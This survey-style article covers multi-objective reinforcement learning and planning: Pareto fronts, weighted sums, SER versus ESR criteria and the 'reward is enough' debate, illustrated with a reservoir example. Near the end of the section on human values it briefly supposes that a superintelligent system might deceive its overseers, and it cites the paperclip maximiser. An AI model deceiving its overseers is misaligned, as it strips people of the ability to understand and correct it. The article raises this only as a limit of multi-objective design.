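# Multi-objective sequential decision making: safety-relevant applications and open research problems

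## What a decision problem with several objectives is

Multi-objective sequential decision making deals with series of decisions that serve several goals at once. For example, a dam operator sets the gates every day, and each setting affects both the farms downstream, which need water in summer, and the towns on the shore, which need spare room in the lake when a storm comes. A doctor adjusts a treatment at each visit, weighing its effect on the illness against its side effects. An *objective* is a goal on which outcomes are scored separately. The subject belongs to artificial intelligence and operations research and draws on two families of methods, planning and reinforcement learning. Planning computes a course of action from a model of how the world responds. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error from numerical feedback. The subject matters for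 safety because one of the objectives is often to avoid harm, such as a flood or a collision, and somebody has to decide how much of another benefit to give up for it.

### One reward, then several

The usual model for a problem with a single goal is the Markov decision process. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, the earlier of the field's two landmark surveys, write it as a list of six items, (S, A, T, R, μ, γ). For a reservoir they could be these:

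- S, the states: every combination of water level and month.
- A, the actions: the possible gate settings.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Rainfall makes this uncertain.
- R(s, a, s′), the reward: a number for the immediate result, such as the water delivered to farms that month.
- μ, the probability of starting in each state.
- γ, the discount factor: a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

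The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how the lake reached its present level.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The simplest policies are deterministic and stationary, so they always choose the same action in the same state. Ten water levels and twelve months make 120 states, and with three gate settings there are 3¹²⁰ such policies, a 58-digit number. A policy can also be stochastic, with the action drawn at random according to set probabilities, or it can depend on the history of earlier states and actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomness is hard to explain to practitioners because part of the decision is left to a random number generator.

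The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. With a single reward, this number ranks all policies. A classical theorem shows that some deterministic stationary policy always achieves the highest value, so choosing actions at random or remembering earlier steps cannot improve on it.

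A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same states, actions and probabilities, but R now returns a *reward vector* with one number for each objective. Adding up these vectors in the same way gives the *value vector* **V**(π), the average total for each objective. Unlike single numbers, value vectors don't always determine which of two policies is better, because one policy may deliver more water while the other prevents more floods.

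Reservoir operators face conflicting objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how they store water through winter and spring to release it in the irrigation season. A fuller lake reduces water shortages on farms but increases the risk of flooding on the shore.

### Four policies for one reservoir

Suppose a council is choosing among four policies. The scores below are invented, and higher is better on both objectives. The last four columns give a weighted sum of the two scores, with weight w on water supply and 1 − w on flood safety.

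| Policy | Water supplied | Flood safety | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| D | 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For example, A would dominate a policy with scores (4, 5), because A supplies as much water and prevents more floods. None of the four policies in the table dominates another. Their order from lowest to highest on water supply is A, D, B, C, and their order on flood safety is the reverse, so every gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If these four are the only options, all of them are on it.

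To go further, the council needs a *utility function* u, which turns a value vector into one number expressing how much somebody values it. Discarding dominated policies already assumes that u is increasing, meaning that more of one objective with no less of the others is an improvement. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a utility function that breaks this condition without a very unnatural idea of reward.

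The simplest utility function is the *weighted sum*, u(**V**) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. It suits goods with a price. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where each weight is the current price per kilo. Because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, one can also replace each reward vector with its weighted sum and solve an ordinary problem with one reward.

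However, no weighted sum makes D the best option. As w rises from 0 to 1, A is best up to w = 0.6, B from there to w = 0.75, and C above that. The midpoint between A and B, at (5, 4.5), equals D on water and is 0.1 higher on flood safety, so it scores higher than D whenever flood safety has any weight. The midpoint's weighted sum is the average of A's and B's, so at least one of those two scores as high as the midpoint and therefore higher than D. If flood safety has no weight, C beats D by 7 to 5. D beats B when w is below about 0.583 and beats A when w is above about 0.615, but it never beats both at the same w.

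A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. In this example, the set is A, B and C.

D could still be a sensible choice. Suppose the council judges each policy by its weaker score, because a failure on either objective would be intolerable. Then A is worth 4, B 3, C 0 and D 4.4, so D is the best. Similarly, the mine's owner may prefer a site that yields some of each mineral, to keep different clients content, although no set of prices would select that site.

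This kind of utility function is harder to compute with. If the rewards in two successive steps are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the undiscounted total is (3, 3), and its weaker score is 3. Taking the weaker score at each step and adding the results gives 0. The standard algorithms rely on adding rewards step by step, so we cannot simply run them on rewards converted to a single number at each step.

### What chance and memory change

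D is on the Pareto front only because the council cannot choose between A and B at random. If the council could toss a coin once, at the start, and then follow A or B for good, the average result would be (5, 4.5), which dominates D. Choosing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 would average (4.8, 4.8), so even a council that looks only at the weaker score would do better on average than with D. But the council would still run the reservoir under either A or B, and a good average does not help a town that floods under B.

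Memory can have the same effect without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, with a single state and three actions whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action has the value (10, 10), while alternating between the other two, starting with the first, gives about (15.8, 14.2). No stationary deterministic policy dominates always taking the third action, but alternating does at any discount factor above 0.5. In a problem with one reward, if no stationary deterministic policy beats a given policy, no policy with memory does either.

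If policies may randomize freely, the value vectors they can reach fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, with deterministic policies at its corners. Grand-Clément proves that every policy on the Pareto front is then optimal for some weighted sum with positive weights, so there are no exceptions like D. Several policies can still be optimal for the same weights. At w = 0.6, A, B and every random mixture of them score 4.8, and an algorithm that solves the weighted problem may return any of them.

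The proof needs all objectives to share the same transition probabilities, which they might not if, for instance, the flood engineers and the irrigation engineers trust different rainfall models. A stationary policy may then no longer be enough to reach the front. Maximising even an equally weighted sum over two models is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow.

When the probabilities are shared, the geometry of the front helps in computing it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. Their algorithm finds a first corner by solving one weighted problem. It then examines the policies that differ from that corner in one state, determines which faces of the solid belong to the front, and repeats this at the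 corners of those faces until none remain. For the reservoir with 120 states and three gate settings, each corner has only 240 such policies to examine, although there may be many corners. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a similar structure holds for problems that score the long-run average cost per step.

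### From the whole front to the user's utility

For a long time, researchers defined the solution as the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues observed that most papers did this and called it the axiomatic approach, because it takes the front as an axiom. They proposed starting from utility instead, because whoever eventually picks a policy will apply a utility function, if only in their head. What to compute should therefore depend on what people know about that function and which policies they would accept. On this reasoning, the full front is necessary only when the utility function is unknown and might not be a weighted sum, and policies can't choose actions at random. Hayes and colleagues built their guide on the same idea. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe the approach as widely adopted and extend it to problems with a single reward.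 Roijers and Vamplew co-wrote all three works, so that description comes from the approach's advocates.

The older view is still common. Luo and Pappas call the front the complete solution, and *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes approximating the true front as the typical goal of learning. Li and colleagues argue for this view on the grounds that weights are sensitive to units, so an objective measured in large numbers can outweigh the others in a weighted sum even when its weight is small. If the water scores in the table are multiplied by 100 and water gets a weight of only 0.1, C comes out best with 70 points against 45.4 for A, although A would win easily at that weight in the original units. Dominance does not depend on units, so the same options stay on the front. The front also remains usable when preferences change.

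That is a good reason to distrust weights set in advance, but a weaker reason to compute every undominated policy when the council already knows something about what it wants. The front can be very large, and many of its policies may differ negligibly. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) assumes a weighted sum of safety, time and energy use, so it aims only for a convex coverage set.

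### A workflow in five steps

Hayes and colleagues turn the utility-based approach into a procedure:

1. Gather whatever is known in advance about the user's utility.
2. Decide which kinds of policy are acceptable.
3. Derive from these two the set of policies to look for.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds that set.
5. If the set has more than one member, give the user a way to select from it.

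The first two steps can run in parallel, but both must be finished before the third. In the first step, the council would say whether its utility is a weighted sum and whether it knows the weights. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) stress in *It's a matter of timescale* that the council must also say whether the utility function applies to results averaged over many runs (scalarised expected returns, SER) or to each run before averaging (expected scalarised returns, ESR).

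The second step is partly ethical. Patients would probably object to a treatment chosen at random. For a dam, Hayes and colleagues reject any policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir, however good its other outcomes.

The third step is then almost mechanical. The table shows the two surveys' taxonomy applied to the reservoir, with utility calculated from average results.

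| Utility function | Chance permitted? | What to look for | For the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, known weights | Either | One deterministic policy | A, at equal weights |
| Weighted sum, unknown weights | Either | A convex coverage set | A, B, C |
| Known, but not a weighted sum | No | One policy, possibly with memory | D, if the weaker score counts |
| Known, but not a weighted sum | Yes | One policy or a random mixture | A with probability 0.6, otherwise B |
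| Unknown, only assumed increasing | No | The Pareto front, including policies with memory | A, B, C, D |
| Unknown, only assumed increasing | Yes | A convex coverage set, to mix from | A, B, C and mixtures of neighbours |

A mistake in the early steps is therefore hard to correct later. If an engineer assumes a weighted sum for convenience, that assumption excludes D before the council sees it, and more computation in the fourth step cannot recover it.

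The choice of algorithm depends mainly on how many policies the third step requires. An algorithm that returns a single policy is enough when the utility function is known and unlikely to change. Otherwise the council needs one that returns a set. Choosing among four policies is easy because everybody can read four pairs of numbers. For a set too large to display, Hayes and colleagues point to methods that estimate the utility function from the user's comparisons of a few results at a time.

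## Deciding which objectives to keep separate

The workflow starts from the user's utility, but somebody must first list the objectives and decide which to score separately. In most projects, an engineer merges them all into one reward. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir with a power station. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power generated at each step, and a penalty for each step in which the farms go short of water. A program learns a policy from these numbers. If the policy behaves badly, the engineer changes the numbers and retrains until the behaviour looks acceptable.

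### Tuning one reward by hand

Some engineers choose the weights with care. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) deals with AI agents that look up documents to answer questions. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. Before training, the researchers tried several coefficients on 3,840 recorded attempts and checked how often adding the progress score changed which of two attempts ranked higher. Choosing 0.25 is still a judgement about how much search progress matters relative to the answer. With that weight, an answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets 0.75 and beats an answer that scores 0.7 after a search that made no progress.

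Hayes and colleagues have five objections to this way of working. One is that the engineer tries only a few rewards, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one available. The four reservoir policies, with their scores for water and flood safety, show how this can happen: A (4, 6), B (6, 3), C (7, 0) and D (5, 4.4). With equal weights the engineer gets A, which supplies too little water. Raising the weight on water to 0.8 produces C, which has the worst flood safety. The engineer goes back to A and never sees B, which has the highest weighted score when the weight on water is 0.7. A systematic sweep of the weights would have found B, though not D, so this objection is mainly to haphazard tuning.

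Hayes and colleagues illustrate the point with two studies of a wet clutch, whose plates run in oil and should engage both quickly and smoothly. In 2012, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues trained a controller with one discounted reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. In 2013, Brys and colleagues tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than those of 2012, though Hayes and colleagues give no figures for the difference. We can't tell how much of the gain came from treating speed and smoothness as separate objectives, because Brys and colleagues also tested more alternatives.

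Tuning the weights also gives engineers a decision that belongs to a government or a council. The weights offer little control over the outcome, since doubling the reward for power doesn't necessarily double the power. In the reservoir example, the water supplied stays at 4 for every weight below 0.6 and then jumps to 6. A council that sees the results of all four policies can choose an outcome directly. But keeping the objectives separate gives the council only part of the decision, because engineers still choose what to measure. The same two policies may rank differently depending on whether engineers count days of flooding or estimate the damage in money.

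Merging objectives into one reward also makes decisions harder to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If the owner asks why it didn't swerve, a robot with one reward can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then judge whether the robot had overestimated the risk or given it too much weight. However, a program that learns from a weighted sum can also provide this explanation if it keeps a separate estimate for each term.

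Finally, keeping objectives separate can help when people change their minds about how to weigh them. A program trained on one combined reward needs more training when the weights change, while a system that already has policies for many trade-offs can switch immediately. This is more useful when preferences change often or training takes a long time. However, the system can only switch between trade-offs among its original objectives, and adding a new objective after deployment is harder.

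### Preferences that no single reward can express

The remaining, mathematical objection is that some preferences do not fit into any single reward that a program can add up step by step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences do fit. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with their probabilities. When the discount factor is allowed to vary from step to step, a single reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

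| Condition | What it requires | A council that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | It cannot compare a flooded town with a lost harvest |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z | Its preferences go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better | It wants as much water as possible with an average flood safety of at least 3 |
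| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | It rejects any chance of a dam failure, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can shrink the importance of a later difference by a fixed factor, but cannot reverse it | It wants each month's gate setting to differ from the last |

The council's preferences violate independence. The council prefers B to C because B's flood safety of 3 meets the limit and C's does not. This preference reverses when a coin toss chooses between each of these policies and A. Tossing between B and A gives (5, 4.5) on average, and tossing between C and A gives (5.5, 3). Both averages meet the limit, so the council prefers the second, which supplies more water.

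Completeness fails when people have no view on how two values compare, which is different from finding them equally important. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot encode goals that involve such incomparable values. A council that cannot compare two values has no utility function either, but it can still use the Pareto front to discard dominated policies.

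Adding memory can fix a failure of the fifth condition. For the council that wants a different gate setting each month, an engineer can add last month's setting to the state so that the reward can depend on it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses a related 2021 result by Abel and colleagues, who showed that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based on the latest state alone gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a more general fix, a small device that keeps track of the relevant past. In its mining example, the agent receives nothing until it reaches a market, and then 1 if it has collected gold or 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Bowling and colleagues show that some reward based on the full history always works if the first four conditions hold. Adding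 memory does not help if any of those four fails.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a problem with several rewards. They prove that if any single Markovian reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) ranks all policies in the desired order, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Designing a new reward therefore gains nothing over choosing the right weights. Apart from trivial cases, no single Markovian reward can reproduce the rankings produced by judging policies by their weaker score, ranking objectives in strict order, or maximising one objective subject to a limit on another. For example, any single reward gives a random mixture of A and B a value between theirs, but a council that goes by the weaker score prefers the mixture with 60% A to both A and B.

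The result depends on what it means to express a goal. If the desired policy only has to score highest, Skalse and Abate point out that a suitable reward exists for every deterministic stationary policy. For D, the reward could be 1 whenever the gates follow D and 0 otherwise. But the engineer would need to know D already. Learning programs also often stop short of the optimum, and this reward would be 0 both for a mistake that floods a town and for one that wastes a little water.

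Even several rewards cannot express every objective. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions about what must remain possible, such as always being able to return to the starting state. A council may insist that the lake never reach a level from which the gates could no longer prevent a flood. An engineer who knows the environment can list those levels and penalise them, but the list would be wrong for another dam. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that none can both express the widest range of objectives and be easily optimised.

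*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a council that rejects any chance of a dam failure can compare policies using two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, if its preferences are otherwise regular. It compares policies on safety first and uses the second number only to break ties. This rule is also appealing for vehicles and aircraft.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

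These results bear on a dispute over *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise a reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames in the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues think that the choice of reward may matter little, because in a world as complex as ours even collecting round pebbles could require persuading people and inventing technology. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case and write that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

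Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that one reward is enough for acquiring knowledge and for imitation, but object that weighted sums miss some solutions, and that an agent that has seen only the total reward has no basis for adapting when its goals change. They add that animals pursue food, water and the avoidance of pain without a single overriding objective. They liken the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Nine of the paper's twelve authors also worked on the guide by Hayes and colleagues, so the two texts are not independent support for the same view.

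The two sides are largely answering different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain where abilities come from, and they explicitly distinguish this from the older hypothesis that rewards can represent all goals. A program might become very capable by collecting pebbles, and none of the theorems above rules that out, but its capability would not make it pursue what a council wants from a reservoir. Vamplew and colleagues have the better case on how to get a program to pursue what people want, since some reasonable preferences fit no single reward and others change after training.

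Their evidence from animals is weaker. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, but a single reward can reflect this if hunger is part of the state. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, replacing one Markovian reward with another cannot produce any of the standard risk-averse utilities of the total reward. This does not refute Silver and colleagues, because in their framework the environment issues the reward and may base it on the whole history. It could therefore issue no reward until the end of a run, and then issue the risk-averse utility of that total.

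A single reward works better when there is only one goal, as in Go, or when everyone accepts the weights and expects them to stay the same. It also suits a known utility function that applies to each run separately, provided the program stores enough information to calculate it. In these cases, finding a set of policies takes more computation and gives the user no useful choice. Weighted sums are also less restrictive when policies can choose actions at random, although *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) warns that it may be unrealistic to assume that every stochastic policy is available.

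### Human values as several objectives

Some of the same researchers had already argued for multiple objectives on safety grounds. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) looked at ethical, legal and safety frameworks for keeping AI beneficial, all of which require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They showed that utility functions can represent such frameworks, but argued that maximising the expected value of a single utility supports them poorly.

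In their 2021 reply, Vamplew and colleagues add that people disagree about ethics, so nobody should expect to specify an AI system's rewards correctly on the first attempt. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage and production. If it keeps these objectives separate and tracks its uncertainty about the trade-off, it can consult a responsible person or shut down safely. People can later review and adjust the trade-off it made.

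One objection is that separating the objectives does not make any of them correct. If the flood score comes from a gauge in the wrong place, a policy can score well while the town floods, however many other scores the engineer adds. Another is that the system must eventually choose. If its choices between gambles meet the first four conditions in the table, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that it acts as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function. Defenders can reply that people may reasonably reject independence or continuity, or that even if a single utility function exists, separate scores help people find and correct it. The second reply seems stronger in that it doesn't depend on how ideal agents behave. It supports using multiple objectives as a useful design practice, which is a more modest claim than the title of the 2018 paper suggests. Vamplew and colleagues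 concede that multiple objectives would not guarantee control over a superintelligent system, which might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand.

### The cost of too many objectives

Separate objectives also become harder to handle as their number grows. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Beliakov and colleagues that discusses about seventeen objectives for buying a tank, covering survivability, lethality, mobility and knowledge. With this many objectives, dominance eliminates very few options. If two tanks have unrelated scores on each objective and there are no ties, one dominates the other half the time with two objectives, but only in one pair out of 65,536 with seventeen. The number of possible weightings also grows. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 286 for four and more than 5.3 million for seventeen.

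Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that most existing methods are designed for two to four objectives, although a jet engine controller may need to balance eight. Methods that learn a policy for every trade-off usually train on randomly sampled weights, which leave most combinations untried when there are many objectives. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in robotics. Exact methods for finding the Pareto front are too slow for high-dimensional problems, and even approximations need a lot of computation. Weighted sums need little, but they hide conflicts between objectives, and weights that work for one task may fail on another.

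Engineers can combine objectives that rise and fall together. Giuliani, Galelli and Soncini-Sessa tried this in 2014. As Park and Sung describe it, they applied non-negative principal component analysis to a fixed set of results from several scenarios. This analysis looks for a few combinations, with no negative weights, that capture most of the variation. Park and Sung's own method adjusts the combinations while the program learns. It replaces the original objectives with a smaller number of new ones, each a weighted average of all the originals. A neural network tries to reconstruct the original rewards from the new ones, and the method changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. All the weights must be positive, because a negative weight would reward the program for making one of the original objectives worse. Any policy the program finds that is optimal for some weighted sum of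 the new objectives is also on the original Pareto front.

Park and Sung tested the method on a simulated road junction with sixteen incoming lanes. Each lane's waiting time was a separate objective, and the method reduced the sixteen objectives to four. They measured the results by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the policies dominate, using all sixteen original objectives. The average hypervolume, excluding the best and worst of eight runs, was 4.4 × 10⁶¹ without reduction and 166.9 × 10⁶¹ with it. An adapted version of non-negative principal component analysis reached 19.4 × 10⁶¹. Allowing negative weights in Park and Sung's method reduced the hypervolume to zero. The method increased hypervolume by a factor of 38, but volumes in sixteen dimensions exaggerate differences. Stretching a region by just over 25% in every dimension would increase its volume as much.

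Reducing the number of objectives also limits the user's choices. If a method averages farm water and hydropower into one score, the council can still decide how much weight to give that score relative to flood safety, but it can no longer favour farms over hydropower in a drought. Combining the objectives for sixteen lanes at one junction may be a smaller loss, unless drivers in one lane always wait longest.

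Scores for rare disasters are poorly suited to this kind of reduction. A score that is 1 in one run out of a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an event that happens in half of all runs. A method that tries to preserve variation may therefore discard the disaster score, even if it matters more to the council than all the others. Engineers should leave such a score out of the reduction and keep it as a separate objective.

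## Average results or results in each single run

The council's choice between SER and ESR depends on whether it cares about average results or about each run, such as a year of operating the reservoir. If **G** is the total discounted reward vector of a single run, the two criteria are:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[**G**]), the utility of the average result.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(**G**)], the average of the utilities of the individual results.

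The two are equal if u is a weighted sum. With any other utility function, they may rank policies differently.

SER suits a service that runs many times for the same people. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. ESR suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once and gains nothing from good results in other patients. Either can suit the same activity, depending on the circumstances. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer allows flexible hours, so SER fits because early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, ESR fits better.

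### A coin toss under each criterion

Suppose again that the council goes by the worse of the two scores, and that each policy earns exactly its listed scores every year.

| Choice | Average result | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 6) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (6, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| D | (5, 4.4) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | (4.8, 4.8) | 4.8 | 3.6 |

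The coin toss still beats D under SER but loses to it under ESR, because each year is worth either 4 or 3, never 4.5. Under ESR, for any utility function, the value of choosing randomly among policies at the start is the weighted average of their values, so it can never exceed the value of the best one.

Variation in results from year to year also matters. If a utility function is concave, as taking the worse of two scores is, a policy's ESR value is never higher than its SER value. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) points out that the best policy under SER can have an ESR value of 0 if it does well on one objective or the other but never on both in the same run.

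Value vectors are therefore not enough to compare policies under ESR. A policy that delivered (5, 4.5) every year would have the same value vector as the coin toss, but it would be worth 4.5 instead of 3.5. This is a problem when the utility function is unknown and the council wants a set of policies to choose from. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues wrote that nobody had defined the right set for ESR. *Distributional Pareto Optimal Multi Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has since proposed one by extending Pareto optimality from average results to whole distributions of results. Its algorithm generates various non-linear utility functions and trains a policy for each. The council would then have to compare distributions, which is harder than reading four pairs of numbers.

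### Harm on several timescales

Some problems call for more than one criterion. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, so one utility function applies to each day. Another applies to each month's total, as in ESR, and to the average over many months, as in SER. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion. The ESR algorithm rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly limit of 400, although some daily doses were too high. The SER algorithm protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. When they multiplied the daily, monthly and long-term utilities together, the third worker got the most toxic task even more often.

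The experiment is weak evidence about the difference between SER and ESR. The monthly utility function adds up the workers' scores, each of which is close to 1 well below the limit and close to 0 well above it. Always giving the third worker the most toxic task scores nearly 2 under either criterion, while the most even schedule scores about 1.4. The ESR algorithm therefore seems to have missed the best policy under ESR. The third worker is sacrificed because the function adds the scores, and an employer who wants to protect everyone should use one that depends on the worst-off worker. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept. Their argument is stronger when they say that people often care about several timescales at once and that no specialised algorithm yet handles this.

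### Remembering earlier rewards

Under ESR, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two steps. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In the second step, the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The utility is again the lower of the two totals.

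An agent that remembers its first reward chooses the other one and ends every run with (4, 4), which is worth 4. An agent that sees only the current state doesn't know which reward it still needs. Half of its runs end with (4, 4), and the rest end with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which are worth 0. Its average is 2, and choosing at random in the second step doesn't help. Under SER, however, choosing at random would be as good as remembering, because the average total is also (4, 4).

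The usual remedy is to add the rewards earned so far to the state, which gives an *augmented state*. For a reservoir, this would contain the water level, the month, and the water supplied and flood damage suffered since the start of the run. The augmented state isn't necessary if the agent always reaches a given state with the same earlier rewards, for example when all rewards arrive at the end of the run.

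### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning program needs rewards only during training, because afterwards its policy chooses actions from the state alone. Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy with augmented states still needs to receive them after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because it must update its running total of rewards. They found no earlier work that had noted this.

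In a video game or online trading, the same rewards are available after training, but for a robot they may not be. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids may measure success with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers that the robot won't have in a home. Rewards in a simulator may depend on internal variables that no sensor can measure in the real world. Even where the sensors exist, they can fail, and the policy then can't track its total reward even though it still receives data about its surroundings.

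Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards. This is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences, because the training records already contain the true rewards. But the model predicts an average, so in the example it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, whichever reward the agent actually received. The policy has never encountered a total of (2, 2) in training, and no policy could use that total to determine which reward to choose next. The policy would choose correctly half the time, so its average would fall from 4 to 2.

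Suppose the agent can also take a safe route that always ends with (3, 3) and so scores 3. The risky route scores 4 with the true rewards but only 2 with predicted rewards, so an engineer who trains with the true rewards and switches to predicted ones at deployment will end up with the wrong policy. If the true rewards won't be available at deployment, Vamplew and Foale recommend training the reward model first and then training the policy on its predictions.

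Their argument rests on worked examples, and they don't measure how large the loss is in real applications. The loss arises here because the reward varies even when the state, action and next state are the same. If those three determine the reward, an accurate model's prediction can replace the actual reward without loss. A prediction may also be suitable under SER. For environments with random rewards, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley had already proposed keeping a total of expected rewards instead of actual ones, so the agent has to learn a reward model anyway.

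### Why the step-by-step equations fail

Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The equation works because rewards add up, so past rewards change every option's total by the same amount and can't affect which option is best. With a non-linear utility function, past rewards can change which option is best. In an example from Peng and colleagues, utility is the product of two totals, and an agent can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) from now on. Taken alone, the first option is worth 1 and the second 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the first option brings it to (1, 11), worth 11, and the second to (10, 10), worth 100.

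Peng and colleagues restore the equation by making value depend on three things: the state s, the reward vector **R** earned so far, and the number of steps left t. When no steps are left, the value is the utility of **R**. Before that,

V(s, **R**, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, **R** + **r**, t − 1)]

where **r** is the next reward vector, discounted back to the start of the run. An algorithm can solve this backwards from the final step. The difficulty is the number of possible values of **R**, so the algorithm rounds them down to a grid. The running time is proportional to |S|²|A|(T/α)ᵈ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps, α is the spacing of the grid and d is the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

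Peng and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid brings the policy as close to the best ESR value as the user wants, provided the utility function is smooth. But the grid may have to be very fine. To get the worse of two objectives' scores within 0.1 of its best possible value over 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem requires a spacing of 0.0005, which gives about 40 billion combinations. They used a spacing of 1 in their experiments.

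One experiment used a simulated taxi serving two to five queues of passengers. With five queues, the method averaged 2.31 on the geometric mean of the queues' totals, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative. But with two queues and the lower total as the utility, it scored 3.0, while a simple policy that served each queue for a fixed time scored 4.07. An optimal policy would have scored at least as high as the simple one, so the method did not find an optimal policy for this utility function. The proof also assumes that the state and action determine the reward, so it does not cover the example from Vamplew and Foale unless the two possible first rewards lead to different states.

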